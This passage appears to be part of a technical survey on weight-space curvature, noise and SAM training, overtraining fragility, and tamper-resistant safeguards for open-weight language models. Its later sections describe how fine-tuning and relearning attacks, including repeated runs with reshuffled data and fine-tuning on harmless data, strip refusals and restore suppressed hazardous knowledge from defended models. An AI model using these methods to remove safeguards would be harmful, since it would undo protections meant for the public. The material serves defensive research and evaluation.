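This fits Chen and colleagues' ordinary model well, because doubling the distance from 0.00005 to 0.0001 per weight roughly quadrupled the increase in loss. At 0.0001 per weight, the formula gives the following curvatures. The traces are estimates from small random noise, as before.

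| Training | Estimated trace | Curvature towards web pages | Curvature towards mathematics | Curvature towards code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,600 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Noise | 400 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weak dropout | 800 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

Noise training cut the trace to about a quarter of its former value, and the curvature along the three fine-tuning directions to between a seventh and a tenth. The model therefore flattened more in these directions than it did on average, the opposite of what happens in the two-network example. If no curvature is negative, the upper limit on curvature in the steepest direction also fell, from about 1,600 to about 400. But the steepest curvature itself may not have fallen, since it could have been far below the limit in the ordinary model.

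The weaker of the two dropout settings does show the pattern from the example. It halved the trace, so the model tolerated random noise better than the ordinary one, and testing only with random noise would have wrongly favoured it. But the curvature towards web pages and code doubled. At the long distance, the loss reached 10.42 for web pages, 11.79 for mathematics and 11.72 for code, compared with 8.53, 7.64 and 8.07 for the ordinary model.

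This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim of a "strict correspondence" between tolerance of noise and resistance to forgetting. They had expected dropout and noise training to give similar results and say they cannot explain the difference. One possible reason is that dropout protects the model against different perturbations. When dropout scales a signal, it effectively scales all the weights that the signal passes through by the same factor, so large weights change more than small ones and many weights change together. Training against that kind of noise may not protect the model against fine-tuning, which changes weights in other combinations. Training with ordinary Gaussian noise may likewise fail to protect it against some changes that Chen and colleagues did not try.

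Chen and colleagues also used a fairly gentle test. They did not choose fine-tuning data to do harm, and they did not search for the worst direction in the noise-trained model. So the experiment supports noise training as a defence against ordinary forgetting in a small model, but it does not show what an attacker could do.

### Noise and worst-case training under attack

A more direct comparison comes from unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. An attacker can often restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the model on a few of the removed examples. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tested whether training against weight changes makes this harder. They started with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, and an unlearning method that trains the model to avoid the answers it should forget. In one variant,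 they averaged the forgetting objective over random noise in the weights. In another, they used SAM, which trained the model to keep the knowledge suppressed even after a small weight change chosen to bring it back.

They measured success by the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model answered wrongly. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives a share of about 0.75.

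| Unlearning method | No attack | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| With noise | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| With SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Before the attack, the three models looked the same. Under attack, the model that unlearned with noise held up better than the plain one in every case, so here too noise training reduced sensitivity to a directed change. SAM did even better, and its lead over noise was largest in the longest attack. After three passes, both methods preserved more forgetting than the plain model, but the gain from noise was only about a quarter of the gain from SAM. Both methods slightly reduced general ability, from 0.44 to 0.41 with noise and to 0.42 with SAM.

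SAM probably had an advantage because its training resembled the attack. The attacker follows the gradient that undoes the forgetting, and SAM trains the model to withstand a short step along the same gradient, whereas random noise barely moves the weights in that direction. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, nobody knew during training what the later fine-tuning data would be, and noise did better over long distances. Fan and colleagues' comparison is slightly uneven because they tested how the strength of SAM affects the results but report no such test for the noise.

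Average-case and worst-case training also differ less than their names suggest. Watts and colleagues note that SAM is thought to reduce the largest curvature when it computes each step from the full data set, and to reduce the trace when it uses one example at a time. Language models train on small batches, so SAM may mostly lower the trace, as noise training does. In Chen and colleagues' small model, SAM with ρ = 1 roughly halved the trace. Sun and colleagues had already proposed a version of training against harmful weight changes in 2020, and reported that it made networks more accurate and more robust.

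### Does more training make a model more fragile?

Researchers also disagree about how long to train. Chen and colleagues found that the basin in their small model widened during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They suggest that training past the point where the loss stops improving much could therefore protect a model against later damage.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report the opposite. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on 3 trillion. The later version was better before fine-tuning, but after instruction tuning it scored up to 3% lower than the earlier one on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on several general benchmarks.

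To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They then either added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights or fine-tuned the model with a fixed learning rate, which controls the size of each step. In both cases, the damage grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. They measured damage as the increase in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The growth is not a side effect of this measure, because a better model starts from a lower perplexity, so the same rise in loss would add less to it.

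Their theory shows how learning more could have this effect. They consider a network that multiplies its input by two square matrices of weights, one after the other, and learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s². But noise in one matrix is multiplied by whatever the other has learned, so each feature also gives the noise another way to affect the output. With noise of standard deviation γ and matrices of size d, learning the feature changes the loss under noise by about

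(2dγ² − s)s.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 then lowers the noisy loss by 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06, even though it still lowers the loss without noise. A longer training run adds more of these weak features, so the model performs better without noise but becomes more fragile.

The two findings may both be right, because they cover different amounts of training. Chen and colleagues' main experiment used about 160 tokens per weight. Springer and colleagues' 30-million-weight models were trained on about 130 to more than 4,000 tokens per weight, and OLMo-1B had been trained on roughly 3,000 by the end. Springer and colleagues did not find the drop in performance in models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or up to about 430 tokens per weight. A basin could widen early in training and narrow later,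 but confirming this would require measuring one model the same way in both stages.

The cause may instead be the gradual reduction in the learning rate that usually ends training, rather than the amount of data. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue for this explanation in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. Suppose the weights are slightly off the bottom of a valley whose curvature is λ. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. If λ is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the original error, and the weights cannot settle there. A rate of 0.01 therefore keeps plain gradient descent out of valleys with a curvature above 200. Reducing the rate to 0.001 raises that limit to 2,000, so training can enter much steeper valleys. Rofin and colleagues caution that nobody has proved that language models behave this way,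 since their optimizers adjust the step for each weight.

Springer and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection. The versions of OLMo-1B came from a single run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in data. In the controlled experiments, every model's learning rate fell to zero by the end, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But a longer run also has more steps at low learning rates, so these experiments do not fully separate the two explanations.

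Watts and colleagues varied the learning rate directly in models with 60 million weights, which they trained on 192 billion tokens. Reducing the rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but reducing it over only the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best balance between learning code and retaining the original text. Higher peak rates also improved this balance, even when they made the model worse before fine-tuning. Both results support Rofin and colleagues' explanation.

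SAM largely removed the problem in the same experiments. When the two models learned code equally well, fine-tuning raised the original loss by about 0.5 in the ordinary model and 0.1 in the SAM model. Ordinary models eventually became more fragile with further pretraining, while SAM models kept improving up to the longest run, at about 3,200 tokens per weight. SAM's advantage remained when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same loss before fine-tuning, so slower training alone does not explain it.

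The effect also appeared at a larger scale. Watts and colleagues took a model with a billion weights, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more, either with SAM or in the usual way. The SAM version forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics. It also lost 40% less when they rounded its weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory. Rounding is not chosen for its effect on the model, so it is closer to random noise than to an attack. SAM therefore improved tolerance of both kinds of perturbation.

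Overtraining resembles highly optimized tolerance in one respect, since optimizing the loss on the original text leaves the model more sensitive to changes the loss does not measure. But in overtrained models, sensitivity to random noise and sensitivity to fine-tuning rose together, so a simple noise test would have revealed the problem. In the dropout model, the two moved in opposite directions, so a noise test was misleading.

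### When noise in the inputs moves the fragility

The clearest example of noise training shifting fragility from some disturbances to others involves noise in a network's inputs rather than its weights. In 2019, Dong Yin and colleagues studied image classifiers trained on pictures with random noise added. These classifiers became better at recognizing noisy pictures and many blurred ones, but worse at recognizing pictures with fog or altered contrast.

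Yin and colleagues explained this trade-off by the scale of the patterns in an image. Random noise disturbs fine detail proportionally much more than broad areas of light and dark, so a classifier trained with noise learns to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. This helps it cope with blur, which also removes fine detail, but makes it more vulnerable to fog and changes in contrast, which alter the broad patterns. Training against deliberately altered images had a similar effect, so the problem was not limited to training with random noise.

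The classifier adapted to one set of perturbations and became more sensitive to another, much like the forest whose firebreaks are in the wrong places for a new pattern of sparks. But Yin and colleagues also found that training with a more varied set of alterations improved robustness across a broad range of corruptions. The trade-off was therefore not the result of a fixed total of fragility, and much of it came from training against too narrow a set of perturbations.

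Training with weight noise could likewise make a model more robust to some changes and less robust to others. Gaussian noise has the same distribution for every weight, whereas fine-tuning, rounding and deliberate attacks each change the weights in their own patterns. To test this, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without weight noise, then compare their performance under many kinds of weight change of equal norm, including the most damaging one a search can find. If the noise-trained model did better under most of these changes but worse under one, it would have the same kind of weakness as the image classifiers.

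## Can a network be trained to resist deliberate modification?

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and change them. These open-weight models are valuable for research, but developers cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them. Any safeguard has to be in the weights, and a little fine-tuning usually removes it. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive further training, so that a model keeps refusing harmful requests or is slow to relearn dangerous knowledge that its developer removed.

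No safeguard can stop someone who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch. The realistic aim is to make removal expensive.

### Rehearsing the attack

One approach is to simulate attacks during training and penalize their success. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR. It starts from a model in which a simpler method has already suppressed the hazardous knowledge. At each step, a program copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might. It measures how far the attack succeeded, computes the gradient that would have made it less successful, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The whole objective is to minimize

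λ<sub>1</sub> × (average of L<sub>resist</sub>(attack(w))) + λ<sub>2</sub> × L<sub>retain</sub>(w),

where L<sub>resist</sub> is low when the attacked copy is still safe, and L<sub>retain</sub> is low when the original model keeps its other abilities. SAM does something similar with a single harmful step, while TAR rehearses a whole short attack.

The choice of L<sub>resist</sub> mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for raising the attacker's loss, it learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attack proceeded normally. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty in the attacked copy, which then spread its predictions over many possible next words in hazardous text.

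TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, using multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25%. The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge and do not contain it.

| Subject | Undefended model | Best earlier defence, after attack | TAR, after attack | Other subjects, undefended | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
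| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

On average, the attacks recovered much less knowledge from models protected by TAR than from those with earlier defences, but TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects by about 10.6 percentage points. TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get past the refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it.

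In 2024, Domenic Rosati and colleagues proposed a different approach called RepNoise. It trains a model to make its internal signals for harmful text look like random noise at every layer, in the hope of leaving nothing for harmful fine-tuning to reuse. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

### The same attack, five times

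Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the released versions of both models. They first ran each of the original attacks five times, changing only the random order of the training examples.

The original TAR paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and a third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the best of the five runs for each attack exceeded 60% accuracy, close to the undefended model. For RepNoise, the most successful run left the model about as harmful as an undefended one at two of the three learning rates in the original evaluation. The original papers' figures were not wrong, since they fell within the range of the new runs, but an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts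 will succeed 83% of the time.

Small changes to the training setup made the attacks more reliable. The defences also failed when the new training data had nothing to do with the hazard. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions, and fine-tuning the TAR model on material it was supposed to remember largely restored its biosecurity score. Harmless data cannot teach a model hazardous knowledge, so Qi and colleagues infer that the defences had probably never removed it.

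With an earlier release of TAR, users could even get some of this knowledge through ordinary conversation. The model scored about 25% in the standard test format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in its usual chat format and graded its full answers. A newer release fixed this, but often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% before the defence to 4.8% after it. It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds. On one test, the rate rose from 22.2% to 32.2%.

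### Misplaced protection or weak testing?

TAR looks at first like a case of highly optimized tolerance. The attacks rehearsed in training are its hazard distribution, and it can fail against other attacks much as a firebreak fails when it is in the wrong place. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that protection varies for some learning rates and types of fine-tuning outside the range used in training.

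However, the reruns do not fit this explanation. A HOT system should withstand the hazards it was designed for, and an attack with its examples in a different order is still essentially one of them. The original tests had tried each attack too few times.

They also emphasized the average success rate across attacks, which can hide a weakness just as averaging over random noise can. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks in the version they examined were variants of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Only two used an efficient form of fine-tuning that got past the defence. If those two had succeeded completely and all the others had failed, the average success rate would have been 7%, even though any attacker could have chosen one of the two.

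For HOT to apply, the defended model should also be more fragile than the undefended one in some respect. The attacks mostly brought hazardous knowledge back towards its original level, which suggests that the defences failed to protect against them rather than introduced a new weakness. TAR did reduce the model's general ability, but that loss was present before anyone attacked the model.

TAR may be the one real exception. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss jumped. They suspect that these gradients caused oversized updates that damaged the model and so stopped the attack. When the early steps were steadier, the loss fell smoothly and the protection largely disappeared. If they are right, the optimization had made the model fragile, and this fragility protected it from the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had tried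 to train much the same trick out of TAR.

Tamirisa and colleagues say they could patch particular vulnerabilities, which suggests that at least some of the gaps were merely hazards the training had left out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that each existing method trains against a narrow class of attacks, and suggests that a more varied set might give broader protection. It also reports that attackers have consistently undone the best fine-tuning and unlearning safeguards within dozens of steps.

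Testing has become more thorough. *TamperBench* (2026) compares 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of attack and varies the training settings for each combination of model and attack, so that a defence can't pass just because the settings were ineffective. *TamperTest* tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after it.

### Keeping fine-tuning in the safe region

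The problem is easier when the defender controls the fine-tuning, for example when a company customizes its model with a client's data. The company can then try to keep the weights inside the safety basin, the region where the model still refuses harmful requests.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, do this by restricting the direction of the update. They subtract the weights of the base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the finished chat model, and call the difference the alignment direction. During fine-tuning they minimize

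L<sub>task</sub> + λ‖u<sub>⊥</sub>‖²,

where u<sub>⊥</sub> is the part of the update at right angles to the alignment direction. They fine-tuned four models to classify news articles, using 1,000 examples of which a tenth were harmful. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave unsafe answers to 43.1% of harmful requests on average. With AsFT they did so for 7.6%, while accuracy on the news task slipped only from 88.3% to 87.8%.

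Yang and colleagues explain this by the shape of the basin. Three models could move 13 to 67 times as far along the alignment direction as along a harmful one and still refuse. But almost every direction, including the random ones that hardly affect refusals, is nearly at right angles to any single direction chosen in advance. If the penalty spares only one direction, it may work mainly by keeping the whole update small. Penalizing movement *along* the alignment direction did not reduce harm, but that penalty would barely have restricted the update. A better control would penalize movement in all directions equally and compare models that had learned the news task equally well.

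The results of Ponkshe and colleagues also count against the explanation, since harmful updates did more damage along the main directions of safety training than along random ones. They also compared the directions of useful, harmful and safety updates, and the overlap between harmful and safety updates was never the largest. However, their experiments filtered updates after training, whereas AsFT applies its penalty during training, when the model can still learn the task another way.

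Another option is to restrict the training data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measure the length of the gradient that each training example produces. A long gradient means that training on the example would push the model strongly away from its present behaviour. Many of the examples with long gradients were harmless questions with very short answers, where a chat model would normally write more. Bach and colleagues drop the long-gradient examples and keep the 20% of examples whose gradients are closest to the median length.

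They fine-tuned three models on four harmless data sets in turn and measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

| Model | All examples | Random selection | Moderate gradients | Task accuracy, all examples | Task accuracy, moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
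| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 54.2 | 58.1 |

Training on a random selection of examples helped a little, so some of the benefit probably comes from training on less data. But choosing examples by their gradients helped much more. The results varied widely between stages, especially for Llama, where the standard deviation was almost as large as the average. Capping the length of each gradient reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B only to 31.2%, so the choice of examples matters as well as the size of the steps. Choosing examples by their gradients adds about 51% to the computation.

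These methods protect a model from careless customization and some contaminated data, but not from someone who has the weights, because that person can leave out the penalty or use every example.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it rather than uncover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove from the final stage of training. The filtering used less than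 1% as much computation as the training.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Still, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' pretraining data. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Adding a defence that disrupts harmful internal signals helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

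A model that lacks harmful knowledge can still learn it quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a model that contains no harmful information by either of two standard measures, yet recovers the harmful ability in one gradient step. The speed of recovery depends on how the weights are arranged as well as on the information they contain.

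A network with two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input by v and then by u, and u is 0, so it always returns 0. Someone wants to teach it to return its input unchanged, which requires uv = 1. With an input of 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)². At a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient step moves u from 0 to 0.01v and leaves v as it was, so the output becomes 0.01v². If v is 1, the network has gone 1% of the way. If v is 10, it has learned the task completely. Before the step, the two versions gave identical outputs and neither contained anything about the task. (With v = 1, a learning rate of 1 would also do it in a single step, so a count of steps means little without the training settings.)

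This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' measurements. But it means that researchers have to attack the team's models to establish that they are resistant, because the absence of dangerous documents in the training data is not sufficient evidence.

### The price of being trainable

There is a general argument that no useful network could resist every directed change. A network can learn because small, well-chosen changes to its weights alter what it does, and attackers rely on the same property. If no weight change of length up to r could alter the loss on any task by more than δ, then fine-tuning that moves the weights no farther than r could not reduce the loss on a new task by more than δ. If δ is very small, the model cannot learn anything useful within that distance.

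In Chen and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the short harmful run moved the weights by 0.071, while instruction tuning moved them by 0.25 or 3.14. A model that resisted every weight change of length up to 0.1 would block the harmful run but still allow instruction tuning. However, an attacker could train for longer. Resistance up to 3.14 would block the instruction tuning too.

A network that can be trained must therefore be somewhat sensitive to directed changes. Untrained networks have this sensitivity too, so explaining it doesn't require a special theory of optimization. It is also compatible with tolerance of random noise, since Chen and colleagues' noise-trained model could still learn new instructions.

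The argument rules out resistance to *all* directed changes, but a defence only needs to block some of them, which is possible in principle. For example, a network could contain two pairs of weights like the one above, with v = 0.1 for a harmful task and v = 10 for a useful one. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step would teach it the whole useful task and only a ten-thousandth of the harmful one. But this would slow down only an attacker who did not think to change the harmful task's v to 10, which anyone who has the weights could do without altering any output.

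In real networks, the harmful and useful parts are also much harder to separate. TAR suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology but also damaged knowledge of harmless biology. Methods that control the fine-tuning do better, but they also interfere with learning when they are strict. AsFT worked well with λ between 0.1 and 10, but accuracy on the new task fell at higher values. When Bach and colleagues kept only the examples with the smallest gradients, harmful requests succeeded even less often than with moderate gradients, but task accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower. Filtering had the smallest measured loss of performance, perhaps because documents are easier to separate by subject than abilities are in a trained network's weights.

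These losses differ so much that they do not seem to reflect a fixed total like the one in Bode's integral. Nobody has shown that a given amount of resistance to harmful fine-tuning requires giving up a given amount of useful learning.

Any such resistance has a limit, so anyone claiming it should state which attacks the claim covers and how much effort they involve. Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to a safe's rating, which may certify only that an expert with common tools will need more than 15 minutes to open it. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, the 10,000 steps probably cost about $200, according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Each step costs more in a larger model, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of whether larger models also take more steps to break.
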